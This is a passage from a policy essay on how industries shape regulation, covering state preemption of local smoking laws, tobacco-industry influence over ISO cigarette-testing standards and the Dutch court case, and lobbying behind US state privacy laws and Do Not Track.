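Michigan provides a cleaner comparison because it preempted local rules for restaurants and bars but not for other workplaces. During the study period, 20 localities there passed workplace laws and two passed restaurant or bar laws. Some evidence on health comes from Oregon, which preempted new local rules but let existing ones stand. An earlier study that Mowery and colleagues cite found that nonsmoking bar and restaurant workers had higher levels of a tobacco-specific carcinogen in the preempted towns than in towns that had kept their ordinances.

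Some cities under preemption still banned smoking in places the state law had left out, such as parks and transit stops. What cities could regulate therefore depended on the exact wording of the preemption clause, and researchers can disagree about what a clause covers. Chakraborty and colleagues count California as preempting workplace rules throughout their study period, but the totals in Mowery and colleagues only add up if California is counted among the states that did not preempt.

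### Snowballs and pressure valves

City ordinances can make a state law more or less likely. They may show that a rule works and is popular, and give businesses in strict towns a reason to want the same rule for their competitors. Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, call this the *snowball effect*. Ordinances may instead reduce pressure on the legislature if the people who cared most stop campaigning once they get what they wanted from their own city, which is called the *pressure-valve effect*.

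To see which was stronger, Shipan and Volden studied three kinds of state law between 1975 and 2000: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and limits on selling cigarettes outside their original packages, since loose cigarettes are easier for children to buy. The data contain 2,256 observations, each covering one state in one year for one policy, and a state leaves the data for a policy once it adopts that policy. For each observation, they calculated what share of the state's population lived in cities with a similar local rule, counting only cities of at least 50,000 people.

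Across all the states, local rules had no detectable effect on state adoption. Shipan and Volden had expected the two effects to cancel out, so they tested whether one would dominate depending on how influential health organisations were in the state and how professional its legislature was.

The score for health organisations, *H*, is based on a survey of officials and political observers. *H* is 2 if health groups were among the state's ten most effective lobbies, 1 if they were only in the top twenty, and 0 otherwise. In the model, each additional percentage point of the population under local rules changes the logarithm of the odds of a state law by (−3.53 + 2.83*H*)/100. Each point therefore cut the odds by over 3% where health groups were weak (*H* = 0), made little difference where *H* was 1, and raised the odds by about 2% where health groups were strong (*H* = 2).

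The evidence for this is thin, though it would be very useful advice for advocates if it were secure. The interaction between local rules and health groups is significant only at the loosest level (p < 0.1, one-tailed). When Shipan and Volden analysed the three policies separately, it was significant only for out-of-package sales. They had no data on local rules for that policy, so they used local youth-access restrictions in general. The survey of lobbies also covered only 1994.

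The result for legislatures is firmer. Professional legislatures pay their members more, sit for longer and employ more staff, so they have more time to notice what cities are doing and more ability to copy it. The interaction was significant at the 1% level in the combined data, and it held separately for government buildings and restaurants when Shipan and Volden measured professionalism by salary. The estimates for restaurants show how large the difference could be:

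| Legislators' annual salary (in 2000 dollars) | Yearly chance of a state restaurant law, no local rules | Yearly chance, half the population under local rules |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4% | Near 0% |
| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

In just over half the states, local smoking restrictions did more to relieve pressure for a state law (the "pressure valve") than to build momentum for one (the "snowball"). Shipan and Volden concluded that antismoking groups should not rely on local campaigns alone, especially in states with part-time legislatures. But they counted any state restaurant restriction as a success, even a requirement for a nonsmoking section, so some local momentum may have led to the kind of weak state law that the industry wanted. They left preemption for later research, although their results didn't change when they excluded the states that preempted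 local laws.

States also copied each other. For a state with four neighbours, each additional neighbour with a restriction raised its odds of adopting one in any given year by 59%. A neighbour's law doesn't reduce the pressure on a state to pass its own, since a law in Ohio doesn't protect nonsmokers in Indiana.

Debates in Congress had a similarly uneven effect. McCann, Shipan and Volden (2015), in *Top-Down Federalism*, counted congressional hearings and bills on tobacco and health over the same years and found that, overall, more of them in one year did not lead to more state smoking laws for government buildings and restaurants in the next. In states with highly professional legislatures, however, one extra four-day hearing was associated with about 50% higher odds of adoption. In states with the least professional legislatures, it was associated with about 30% lower odds of a restaurant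 law, perhaps because legislators were content to leave a contentious subject to Washington.

Health lobbyists seemed to matter here too, but the interaction was significant only for restaurants. The estimated rise in the odds was 30 to 40% where a fifth of all lobbyists worked for health organisations, but in the average state only about 8% did. McCann and colleagues also warn that Congress and the states may have been reacting to the same events. They compared one year's hearings with the next year's laws, but this only partly controls for the problem. If their results are right, a national debate that produces no law can still help advocates in states that have the staff and lobbyists to use it, and may hold back action in others.

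### Who paid to enter so many venues

By 2001, 3,292 municipalities had ordinances restricting smoking. Health groups did not need to pay for a lobbyist in each one. If they had, most of these laws would not exist, and the theory that fighting in many venues exhausts the poorer side would have been right.

Entering a venue often meant spending an evening at a council meeting. Until the late 1980s, local and state nonsmokers' rights groups did most of the campaigning, sometimes with help from the local health department or a local branch of a charity such as the American Cancer Society. Their members already lived in the city, and many had joined because they disliked breathing smoke. The tobacco industry, by contrast, had to send people in and hide who had sent them. The invented example in the previous section assumed instead that each side paid the same amount to enter a venue.

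Money still strongly affected how far the campaign spread. California from 1988 and Massachusetts from 1992 used tobacco taxes to fund local policy work, and local ordinances then surged in both states. Those two states had most of the complete bans that cities had passed by the end of 1998. In California the share of indoor workers in smoke-free workplaces rose from 35% to 65% between 1990 and 1993, so a well-funded local strategy could cover a large population quickly. National funding for tobacco control also grew during the 1990s, but new clean-air ordinances fell sharply after a record 180 in 1993. Hobart and colleagues call the results of the extra money mixed.

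Passing an ordinance was also cheaper than defending one in court. Puyallup, Washington, adopted the state's first smoke-free restaurant ordinance, and local restaurant owners sued with financial support from the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. City officials thought they would win but couldn't match the industry's spending, so the city repealed the ordinance in 1994. When Hobart and colleagues wrote several years later, no other locality in Washington had passed one. The lawsuit had apparently raised the amount that every other city in the state could expect to spend if it passed an ordinance.

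Relying on volunteers and willing councils also leaves some people out. California's 1994 workplace smoking law had many loopholes, and local governments closed some of them over the following decades. Chakraborty and colleagues cite research showing that those that did tended to be larger, richer, more urban and whiter. Another study they cite found that before the national ban on selling tobacco to people under 21, counties with higher poverty rates and larger Black populations were less likely to be covered by such a ban.

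So the prediction failed in the cities, where the poorer side could take part at little expense, but did better at the state level. The industry could win in a few dozen legislatures instead of 3,292 places, and there it had permanent lobbyists while the volunteers had to travel. The volunteers could take part at little expense partly because ordinary people could describe the harm from experience. Parents worried about chatbots may be able to do the same at a city council or a state hearing, but volunteers would find it much harder to explain what is wrong with a frontier developer's risk assessment.

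### Repeal and what remains

Health groups first tried to stop preemption from spreading. In 1996 five national organisations, including the American Lung Association and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, formed a team called the "Preemption Strike-force" to advise state coalitions. Legislatures passed fewer preemptive laws from about that time, although nobody has shown that the team caused the decline.

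States were slower to repeal preemption. Maine stopped preempting local rules on tobacco displays in 1997, and in 2002 Delaware became the first state to repeal preemption of local smoking restrictions. Illinois, Iowa, Louisiana, Mississippi, Nevada, New Jersey and Oregon followed, some as part of a statewide smoke-free law, and North Carolina repealed its provision for certain settings. South Carolina's courts ruled that state law did not stop cities from restricting smoking, while courts in New Hampshire and Washington read ambiguous statutes as preempting local rules. According to CDC's *State Preemption of Local Tobacco Control Policies* (2011), the number of states preempting local smoking restrictions fell from 18 at the end of 2000 to 12 at the end of 2010.

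Over the same decade, the number of states preempting local limits on tobacco advertising stayed at 18, and the number preempting local youth-access rules rose from 21 to 22. CDC, the federal public health agency, suggests that by the time campaigners learned repeal was possible, their local efforts were mostly about smoke-free air. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had also made advertising rules legally risky. Preemption seems to have lasted longest where campaigners had mostly stopped trying to pass the local laws it prevented.

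Some states have since repealed preemption. Colorado restored local powers over tobacco in 2019. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Better Tobacco Control Policy Starts Locally* (2022) reports that voters there had approved at least nine local tobacco taxes, and it also describes Tennessee as reversing preemption. In February 2026 the ANR Foundation, an affiliate of the advocacy group Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, reported that Gallatin, Tennessee, had passed a smoke-free ordinance.

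Overall, though, state preemption has hardly changed. The federal government's goal is for no state to preempt local tobacco control, but 31 did in both 2018 and 2023, according to *Eliminate policies in states, territories, and the District of Columbia*, a progress page from the Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion. Some states have also added preemption while changing other tobacco policies. *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US* found that as states revised their minimum ages for buying tobacco, the number with preemption in those laws rose from 19 to 26 by 2022. Ohio enacted a law, effective in April 2024, that overrode existing local rules on tobacco and nicotine products, according to the ANR Foundation's *ANRF Smokefree Lists and Maps Quarterly Update*.

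How much preemption now harms residents depends on their state's own smoking law. Chakraborty and colleagues list 11 states that preempted local workplace smoking rules throughout 1999 to 2021. Five of them (California, Connecticut, South Dakota, Utah and Washington) are on the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' 2026 list of states with strong smoke-free laws, and North Carolina has a strong law for restaurants and bars. The other five are Florida, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Virginia. Vacuum preemption amounts to deregulation, according to JPHMP Direct's *The Consequences of Preemption on Population Health*, which counted eight states with it.

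Even the strong laws need defenders, because cigar businesses have been seeking exemptions from state and local smoke-free laws, according to Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights' *UPDATE* (2025). The groups that would oppose these exemptions have less money than before. The ANR Foundation maintains the database of local laws on which most of the research above relies, and it promotes a model ordinance that cities can adopt instead of drafting their own. In July 2026, the foundation announced in its *ANRF Smokefree Lists and Maps Update* that it had lost several streams of federal funding and would publish fewer free lists and maps of local laws.

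## How the tobacco industry wrote the cigarette testing standard

When tobacco companies fought city smoking bans, they faced residents who could walk into a council meeting. They met far less opposition in TC 126, the technical committee that decides how laboratories measure cigarette smoke. The committee belongs to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private federation of national standards bodies. European law now limits the emissions of a cigarette sold in the EU to 10 milligrams (mg) of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide, and requires laboratories to check them with ISO's methods.

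### What the smoking machine misses

A laboratory machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff from a cigarette once a minute until a butt of fixed length is left. The tobacco industry's research association, CORESTA (2006), said that the main national and international tests had shared this puffing pattern since the late 1960s.

People smoke differently from the testing machine. Manufacturers put tiny holes in filters, and when the machine puffs, fresh air comes in through the holes and dilutes the smoke. A smoker's lips and fingers cover many of the holes. Smokers who find the smoke weak may also take bigger puffs, or more of them.

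RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, measured the difference in 2018 with a test called Canadian Intense, in which the laboratory covers the holes and the machine puffs harder. Every filter cigarette on sale in the Netherlands came out well above the legal limits, according to Rechtbank Rotterdam (2022), the court that later heard a case about it. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), from the website of the foundation that brought the case, puts real emissions at two to three times the ISO figures on average. For some brands the gap is much larger. Nieuws.nl's *College wijst strengere meetmethode sjoemelsigaretten af* (2026) gives a maximum of more than fifteen times, and DutchNews.nl's *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022) gives 26 times for tar. (DutchNews.nl describes this as 26 times the official norm,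 but that would be 260 mg of tar from one cigarette, so the comparison is more likely with the ISO result for the same brand.)

The choice of test was therefore a policy choice. A 10 mg limit allows the cigarettes now on sale when they are tested with ISO's method, but would ban them under Canadian Intense. Legislators could have paired the stricter test with a higher limit, but they would then have had to publicly defend a figure closer to what smokers inhale. Manufacturers could also pass ISO's test easily by adding holes to the filter, which lower the machine's reading more than they lower the smoker's dose.

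### How the method became law

As with the smoking bans, the best evidence of how the committee worked is in the tobacco companies' litigation documents. Stella Aguinaga Bialous and Derek Yach searched them for terms such as "ISO" and "CORESTA", and published the results in the journal *Tobacco Control* in 2001. Shatenstein notes in *Smoke in the machine* that Yach ran the World Health Organization's (WHO's) tobacco programme, so the study came from a party to the argument. But much of it consists of what tobacco employees wrote to each other.

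CORESTA's scientists, who mostly worked for tobacco companies, usually developed and tested a method first. TC 126 then took it up as a proposed standard and sent back to CORESTA almost any question that needed more study. ISO's members, one standards body per country, voted on the draft. Finally, governments cited the finished standard in their laws.

In a 1993 letter, a Philip Morris employee described CORESTA as "100% controlled by the industry" and TC 126 as about 80% industry. The employee wrote that the best approach was to do all the technical work in CORESTA and then have ISO endorse it. Of the 52 people at the committee's 1995 plenary in South Africa, only seven said they represented their national standards body, besides two from the German secretariat. Bialous and Yach found that most people involved in the committee's work represented the industry, though the attendance figures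 don't prove that the other 43 worked for tobacco companies. The chair was a former Imperial Tobacco employee who, according to the documents, invented a type of ventilated filter.

Tobacco companies benefited from controlling the details of the testing standard. In the late 1980s Philip Morris knew that the European Community was going to limit tar to 15 mg, and Marlboro was then testing at about 15.5 mg. A company team covering 23 national markets spent three years harmonising the countries' test methods. Marlboro tested at about 14.5 mg under the resulting ISO method, although a Philip Morris manager wrote in 1993 that "no product change ever took place."

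### Openings for outsiders

Outsiders could have intervened at every stage, but CORESTA was the hardest to enter. Its 1996 minutes record a plan to invite government laboratories into its work on hand-rolled cigarettes only after its members had settled the method and only validation remained. A health group would have needed a laboratory to take part even then.

A national committee was easier to join. These committees work out their countries' positions at ISO, so a health agency could argue its case without travelling abroad. But persuading one committee secured only one country's vote. Changing the standard required allies in many countries and people free to attend meetings as far apart as China and South Africa.

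Public laboratories sometimes made a difference. In October 1996 the British standards body proposed changes to the smoking methods, and at an ISO meeting in Williamsburg that month government laboratories asked for a say, with ISO's support. CORESTA decided to hold back its own revised methods until it saw what ISO would change. The industry had to adjust, but these laboratories had equipment and official standing that a charity would lack.

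Health groups were most used to working with legislatures. Canada's government modified the ISO method to show yields under both regular and intense smoking. Health groups objected to the method when the EU began lowering its tar limit in 2000, but the EU kept it because there was no other international standard. The industry had dominated the only international committee, so even sympathetic legislators had little else to cite. Philip Morris recognised this advantage in a 1990 document. Local authorities often lacked technical experts, the company wrote, and dealing with them could mean facing the anti-smoking lobby, whereas governments often accepted a "precooked" solution from a credible international organisation.

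Few health groups tried to take part, so the industry didn't need to shut them out. Bialous and Yach concluded that health groups had largely underestimated the importance of ISO's committees. This fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, since hardly any voters knew the committee existed.

### The industry's defence

Richard Baker, a scientist at British American Tobacco (BAT), replied on the industry's behalf in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, first published in 2002. The German cigarette manufacturers' association sponsored the journal that published it, and Baker thanked at least 20 colleagues at rival companies for their help, according to Shatenstein.

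Bialous and Yach had traced both the ISO test and the American one to CORESTA, but Baker was right that the American test came first. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a government agency, specified its test in 1966, three years before CORESTA published one. Pillsbury's *Review of the Federal Trade Commission Method for Determining Cigarette Tar* traces the FTC's method to a 1964 one with the same 35-millilitre, two-second puff. Industry control of CORESTA therefore can't explain where the gentle puff came from. It is a better explanation for why the puff stayed the same for so long and for who settled the details.

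Baker replied that tobacco companies made up only 44% of the committee's membership. Shatenstein answered that nearly all the rest were the companies' partners and suppliers. Suppliers do take part. For example, Cerulean, which works with CORESTA on smoke testing, says in its marketing that it advises on ISO standards through national bodies and leads some of the working groups.

Baker mainly defended the test as a way to compare cigarettes under identical conditions. No machine can predict what a person will inhale, because no two people smoke alike. The FTC had given the same warning in 1967. Baker also pointed out that health authorities had used machine yields to set tar limits, and governments do share the blame for that. But Philip Morris had prepared the new ISO method with a legal limit in mind, so the industry can hardly have thought the numbers were only for comparison.

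The test is also poor for comparing brands. The Dutch results suggest that it understates some brands by a much larger proportion than others. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one brand tests at 1 mg of tar but delivers 15 mg, while another tests at 8 mg and delivers 16 mg. The first appears to have an eighth as much tar as the second, but a smoker gets nearly the same amount from both.

Philip Morris made much the same complaint when BAT sold a cigarette called Barclay as having only 1 mg of tar. Barclay's filter drew in air through channels that smokers' lips tended to close, which raised the tar delivered to 5 mg. BAT answered that all ventilated cigarettes deliver more to people than to machines. The companies argued about this at ISO meetings from 1985 to 1988. In 1989 they agreed that CORESTA would write a new test for channel filters and keep the existing one for conventional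 filters. The industry could therefore deal with blocked ventilation when a competitor's sales were at stake.

Baker also argued that smokers who switch to low-tar cigarettes make up for only part of the difference in the short term, so they do take in less. If that's right, the reduction is still smaller than the printed numbers imply.

### Health bodies inside and outside the committee

ISO (2013) later reviewed evidence on how people really smoke, including how they puff and block the filter holes. Its brief was to recommend new test conditions "in addition to the existing ISO standard". WHO instead asked TobLabNet, its network of tobacco laboratories, to develop separate methods. *Comparison of WHO SOPs, CORESTA CRMs and ISO Standards* (2017), by scientists at two Imperial Brands companies, compares these with the industry's and ISO's methods. Rival methods could give legislators the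 alternative they lacked in 2000, but they require a network of laboratories, which few advocacy groups could pay for.

ISO currently lists WHO as a liaison organisation to TC 126, along with the European Commission and the Framework Convention Alliance, a coalition that supports WHO's tobacco treaty. CORESTA and two tobacco trade associations have the same status. Liaison organisations can contribute, but only national standards bodies can vote. The committee now has groups working on heated tobacco, nicotine pouches and vaping products, so health bodies have a chance to influence the tests for these products much earlier than they did for cigarettes.

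In 2018 the Dutch agency RIVM left the Dutch, European and ISO tobacco groups after six years, because it thought the industry had too much influence and public health got too little weight. In those groups, RIVM and the national product safety authority, the NVWA, had faced about eight industry delegates. The subtitle of *Meetmethode tabak*, a newspaper article on the withdrawal (de Vries, 2018), translates as "Now the industry decides". That was a fair worry, since the industry delegates had lost their main opponents on the Dutch committee. But RIVM had been outnumbered for years, and staying would have lent its name to the results.

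### The Dutch court case

In the summer of 2018 the Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, a Dutch campaign group, turned to the NVWA, the Dutch product safety regulator. With allies that included heart specialists and the city of Amsterdam, it asked the agency to withdraw cigarettes that exceeded the EU's emission limits when people smoked them normally. The NVWA refused because the cigarettes passed the ISO test, the only one named in EU law, and the group then went to court.

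The Rotterdam court found that only the foundation had standing. It ruled that thirteen other organisations, including a hospital and associations of lung doctors and paediatricians, had no direct interest because their stated purposes and activities did not cover this aspect of public health. Amsterdam's executive also lacked standing because no law specifically made this its task. The doctors had far more medical expertise than most campaigners, but the court required an organisation whose purpose was to prevent smoking.

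The Rotterdam court referred the main questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in case C-160/20. The Court of Justice's press release, *Filter cigarettes* (2022), explains that tobacco companies' part in writing the standards did not invalidate the law, because the WHO treaty does not forbid all industry participation. The standards bound manufacturers, who could get them from national standards bodies, but not the public, because the EU had never published them in its Official Journal. Where the standards did not apply, the test had to suit a cigarette "consumed as intended".

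That gave the foundation an opportunity, and in November 2022 the Rotterdam court ruled in its favour and gave the NVWA six weeks to begin proper enforcement. The NVWA, the health ministry and the tobacco companies appealed, and the appeals tribunal sent further questions to the Court of Justice. In April 2026 the Court ruled that people must be able to read such standards free of charge, at the EU's expense, according to its press release *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026). But the foundation already had access to them, so it could not demand a different test on the ground that they were unpublished. On 13 October 2026 the appeals tribunal overturned the Rotterdam ruling. The decision is final, according to Blik op nieuws' *NVWA hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten*.

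The right to free access matters beyond tobacco. Clarke-Williams (2026), in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access*, suggested that ISO might have to open many of its standards. CEN and CENELEC (2026), which are also writing Europe's AI standards, welcomed the judgment and stressed that it left copyright protection untouched. For an organised campaign, though, the price of the cigarette standards was a small obstacle compared with the years of committee work it would have taken to change them. The four that the law names cost €293 in total, at prices a Dutch minister gave the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

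EU law now works like ceiling preemption on measurement, since no member state may enforce the limits with a stricter test. The Dutch government wants a better test. At a hearing in March 2025, its lawyer asked the European Commission to use its power to change the method, according to TabakNee's *EC ordered to tackle rigged cigarette at EU Court hearing*. The Commission's lawyer replied that member states could not choose their own method. The foundation now hopes for a new method in the coming revision of the EU's tobacco law, which would move the question from the courts back to legislators.

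## Privacy law in the states, in Congress and in a web standards group

In 2017, California's legislature let a privacy bill stall under pressure from technology companies. A year later it unanimously passed the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the first state law to give Americans general rights over the data that businesses hold about them. The companies still had lobbyists in 2018, but Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had by then collected enough signatures to put his own privacy law before the voters.

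### The ballot threat in California

Mactaggart relied on money rather than a mass membership to get his privacy initiative onto the ballot. CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?* puts his spending at $3.2 million, and CapRadio's *How One California Voter Conquered the Trillion Dollar Tech Industry* (2018) puts it at nearly $3.5 million. In *Testimony of Alastair Mactaggart* (2019), he told a US Senate committee that he had gathered 629,000 signatures and needed 366,000.

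Since 2014, California has let sponsors withdraw an initiative if they reach a deal with the legislature before the state finalises the ballot. In 2018 the deadline was 28 June. Governor Jerry Brown signed the CCPA that day, less than two hours after the Assembly passed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Negotiating and name-calling as California lawmakers head off ballot battles* (2018).

Before the initiative, failed talks would have meant no law, which suited the companies. With the initiative, failure would lead to a public vote and possibly a law that legislators would struggle to change, because California's constitution stops them from amending a statute that voters have passed unless the statute itself allows it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the initiative rated 10 for strictness and had a 60% chance of passing. If the companies refused a deal, they could expect a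 6 on average, instead of the 0 they would have got without the initiative, and would have to pay for a campaign. They should therefore accept a bill rated 6 or slightly higher. Mactaggart should accept a 6 or slightly lower to save the cost of his own campaign.

The companies put up $1 million to fight the measure, then decided they would rather not campaign publicly against privacy. Under the deal, Californians gained the right to find out what information a business has about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. The companies won a provision that let people sue only over certain data breaches. Mactaggart thought the bill achieved nearly everything he wanted, and he preferred securing it to risking a loss in the election.

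Soft-drink companies used the same threat on the same day. They had spent more than $7 million gathering signatures for an initiative that would have made all local taxes harder to pass, and they dropped it in return for a 12-year ban on new local soda taxes. Tobacco companies had sought similar limits on what cities could do. Public health groups had no part in the negotiations, and the American Heart Association's policy director for the issue said he was surprised at how well everyone had kept them secret. Ballot threats therefore help any group with enough money to mount one. Mactaggart accepted that this gives rich people enormous leverage, but argued that it was necessary when an industry already had a grip on the Capitol.

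Mactaggart had left the law open to amendment by accepting a statute. IAPP's *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature?* reported that legislators published a first round of changes within weeks, and he later told the Senate that his coalition had held off industry attempts to weaken key parts. In 2020 he took Proposition 24 to the voters, and KQED (2020) reported that it was passing with 56% of the vote in an early count. The measure created a state privacy agency and tightened the rules on sensitive data such as location and race. It also limited the legislature to amendments that further the law's purpose, so legislators can strengthen the law by an ordinary majority but would need the voters' approval to weaken it. Some privacy advocates, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in California, opposed the measure, but they had far less say over its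 text than Mactaggart, who was paying for it.

### How Virginia's law became the model

Virginia passed the second state privacy law in 2021, in a session that lasted a few weeks. Its chief sponsor, state senator Dave Marsden, told The Markup (2022) that an Amazon lobbyist had written the first draft. Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections*, which draws on confidential company documents, reported that Amazon had killed or undermined privacy protections in more than three dozen bills across 25 states.

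Virginia's privacy law lets residents ask a company to show, correct or delete their data, and opt out of having it sold. But they have to ask each company separately, they can't sue, and companies may collect almost any data they want if they disclose it. The law's draft was based on the Washington Privacy Act, a Washington State bill that Microsoft and other companies had shaped. That bill never passed, mainly because legislators disagreed about whether people should be able to sue.

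The Virginia Public Access Project's *HB2307* page lists seventeen organisations that reported lobbying on the bill. They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, a carmaker and a gas company, but no consumer or privacy group. Disclosing lobbying on individual bills is voluntary, so the list may be incomplete. Consumer groups did object to the bill. In *Virginia Legislature, Ignoring Consumer Groups, Steamrolls Bad Privacy Bill toward Enactment* (2021), the Consumer Federation of America complained that legislators were ignoring its requests for significant changes.

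Amazon got its draft into law cheaply. *Laboratories of Capture*, a study by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland for the campaign group Issue One, found that the company spent about $320,000 on lobbying on all subjects in Virginia over two years and gave $277,500 in political donations in 2020. The total is less than a fifth of what Mactaggart spent to get a law in California.

Lobbyists then took the model to other states. The State Privacy and Security Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, lobbied in at least 32 states, according to Politico (2024). In Utah, one of its lobbyists helped develop the bill's text and appeared at the hearing as an adviser. In Maryland, Sara Love, the sponsor of a stronger bill, said the coalition sent it back rewritten to match Virginia's law or a similar one. Local business groups often argued publicly against strict bills, as restaurant owners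 had once done for tobacco companies.

EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *State of Privacy 2025* (2025), by a privacy group and a consumer group, graded the 19 state laws passed by the end of 2024:

| Grade | States |
|---|---|
| B | California, Maryland |
| C | Colorado, New Jersey, Minnesota, Oregon, Delaware |
| D | Connecticut, New Hampshire, Montana |
| F | Rhode Island, Texas, Kentucky, Nebraska, Indiana, Virginia, Utah, Tennessee, Iowa |

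The grades reflect what the two groups campaign for, especially strict limits on collecting data and a right to sue, so a business group would grade the same laws differently. But the two groups and the industry roughly agree on which laws are lenient, since lobbyists kept recommending the ones that got failing grades.

### Lobbying or imitation

Francis (2025), in *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, counted 18 of the 19 laws as versions of the Washington bill. States often copy each other, so this alone is weak evidence that lobbyists were responsible. Francis suggests that California's law was a poor model because it kept changing, from an initiative to a hurried statute and then through another initiative and years of regulations. A footnote adds that coordinated lobbying may also have played a part. Francis works for the Future of Privacy Forum, which gets money from technology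 companies and supplied the expert whom Marsden presented to Virginia's senators as neutral. These ties are a reason to check the argument but don't justify dismissing it.

The early bills are a good check because legislators wrote them before there was a Virginia law to copy. *Copycat CCPA Bills Introduced in States Across Country*, a survey by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, found that most states were copying California, in Mississippi's case almost word for word. Washington was the outlier. Those bills then failed, and in Connecticut and Texas legislators replaced them with groups to study the issue, according to Troutman Pepper (2021), another law firm. California's 2002 law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches had spread to every state by 2018, so states had no general objection to following California.

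Imitation alone therefore can't explain why the model changed. The instability of California's law may have deterred some legislators, but the Washington bill was hardly more stable. Its sponsors rewrote it over several years, and it had never become law anywhere.

Lobbying explains the change better, and it worked largely by encouraging imitation. The coalition and its allies told each state that a different law would confuse consumers and burden local firms, an argument that grew stronger with every state that agreed. Whitney Westerfield, a Kentucky senator who had sponsored a stricter bill, said everyone told him that Virginia was the model and nobody could explain why. Once ten states had similar laws, a legislator with no staff had a good reason to copy them, even without meeting a lobbyist.

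The effect of the lobbying is harder to measure because companies lobbied almost everywhere, leaving no group of states without lobbyists for comparison. They also failed sometimes, even in a small part-time legislature like Montana's. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican senator there, based a bill on Connecticut's law, which adds some protections to those in Virginia's. The coalition's lobbyist privately urged him to use something weaker, then promoted the Connecticut model in Maryland three months later. Zolnikov objected that his state deserved the same rights as others, and mostly kept his text.

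In Maine, a strict privacy bill drew 256 lobbying reports in 2024, more than any other bill that session, including the state budget. Neither it nor a rival bill that followed the industry model passed. Individual companies and trade groups didn't need to spend much. The coalition reported about $44,000 and Meta about $20,000.

States can amend their privacy laws after passing them, and nine of the 19 did so in 2025. Connecticut banned targeted advertising to under-18s, and Oregon banned the sale of precise location data. In June 2026 Vermont became the 23rd state with a comprehensive law, which the Future of Privacy Forum ranks among the broadest in the country, though it too follows Connecticut's. No state passed a new comprehensive privacy law in 2025. Zeng and colleagues see the failure of every industry-written bill that year as a sign of resistance, but legislators may have been busy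 with other issues.

### Congress and the price of a national law

Advocates disagree about what companies wanted from these state laws. In *Big Tech is Trying to Burn Privacy to the Ground*, Snow (2024), an ACLU lawyer, compares the weak laws to the tobacco industry's Accommodation Program. Snow thinks the companies were preparing to complain about a "patchwork" and ask Congress for ceiling preemption. Advocates quoted by The Record think the companies wanted to take away Congress's reasons to act. Both could be right, because a company that likes most state laws does well if Congress does nothing, and better if Congress copies those laws and overrides the rest.

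The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have limited what data companies could collect, banned discriminatory uses of data and let people sue. In exchange, it would have overridden most state privacy laws. A House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2, and both opponents were California Democrats. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, said that the bill did not guarantee Californians the protections they already had. The full House never voted on it.

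Both sides of the disagreement wanted strong privacy law. Only five states had passed comprehensive laws by then, so the bill offered most Americans rights they had never had. EPIC, which works mainly in Washington, supported it. Californians already had a law, an agency to enforce it and a guarantee against weakening it, and the bill would have taken away much of their power to pass stronger protections. National groups without the staff to campaign in dozens of state capitals also had more to gain from a single national law than groups that had already won in their own states.

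In 2024, leaders of both parties initially backed a similar bill, the American Privacy Rights Act. The ACLU and 55 other organisations opposed its preemption clause. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) joined them in asking for a national minimum standard that states could exceed. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund say the bill stalled because members of Congress disagreed about another part of it, the anti-discrimination rules.

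The 2026 bill offered much less in exchange for preemption. In February 2025 Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, set up a privacy working group with nine members, all Republicans. Their SECURE Data Act was introduced on 22 April 2026, according to *SECURE Data Act* (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, 2026). It would preempt almost all state privacy laws. ArcaMax reported that it draws on the laws of Virginia and Kentucky and differs significantly from California's. The Virginia text began with an Amazon lobbyist and spread to some twenty states in the five years before the federal bill drew on it.

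StateScoop (2026) reported that committee members split along party lines at a hearing on 3 June. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) lists four witnesses: a software trade association, the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, a lawyer who used to enforce privacy law in Texas, and EPIC. Privacy groups that had disagreed over the 2022 bill had little to disagree about this time, because the new bill would override California's law and give Virginians roughly the protections they already had.

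Supporters of preemption have a reasonable point about cost, but the more the state laws agree, the less a business saves when Congress replaces them with one. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, argues that the patchwork is expensive for businesses and confusing for consumers. It also finds that the state laws agree on most things, including definitions, consumer rights and enforcement. The two main points of contention it names are whether companies always get a chance to fix a violation before the state can penalise them, and whether they must obey a browser signal that opts a person out of every site at once. Engineers and advertisers had already spent years trying and failing to settle the second question.

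### Do Not Track and the signal that replaced it

Do Not Track was a short line of text that a browser added to each request it sent to a website or advertising network, signaling that the user did not want to be tracked. It could not block tracking, so it worked only if the companies receiving it chose to comply, and they first had to agree on what complying meant.

The Federal Trade Commission endorsed the idea in 2010. The next year the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a private body that writes technical standards for the web, set up a working group on it. The members came from browser makers such as Mozilla and Microsoft; Google, Yahoo and other companies that depended on advertising revenue; advertising trade groups; universities; and advocacy groups, including EFF. The public-interest side included people with real technical expertise, whereas health groups had mostly been missing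 from the committee on cigarette testing.

The group had little trouble with the format of the signal but couldn't agree on what a company should do when it received one. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting most data about a person's movements across sites. Advertisers were willing to stop using the data to target advertisements, but wanted to keep collecting it for purposes such as market research and counting how often someone had seen an advertisement.

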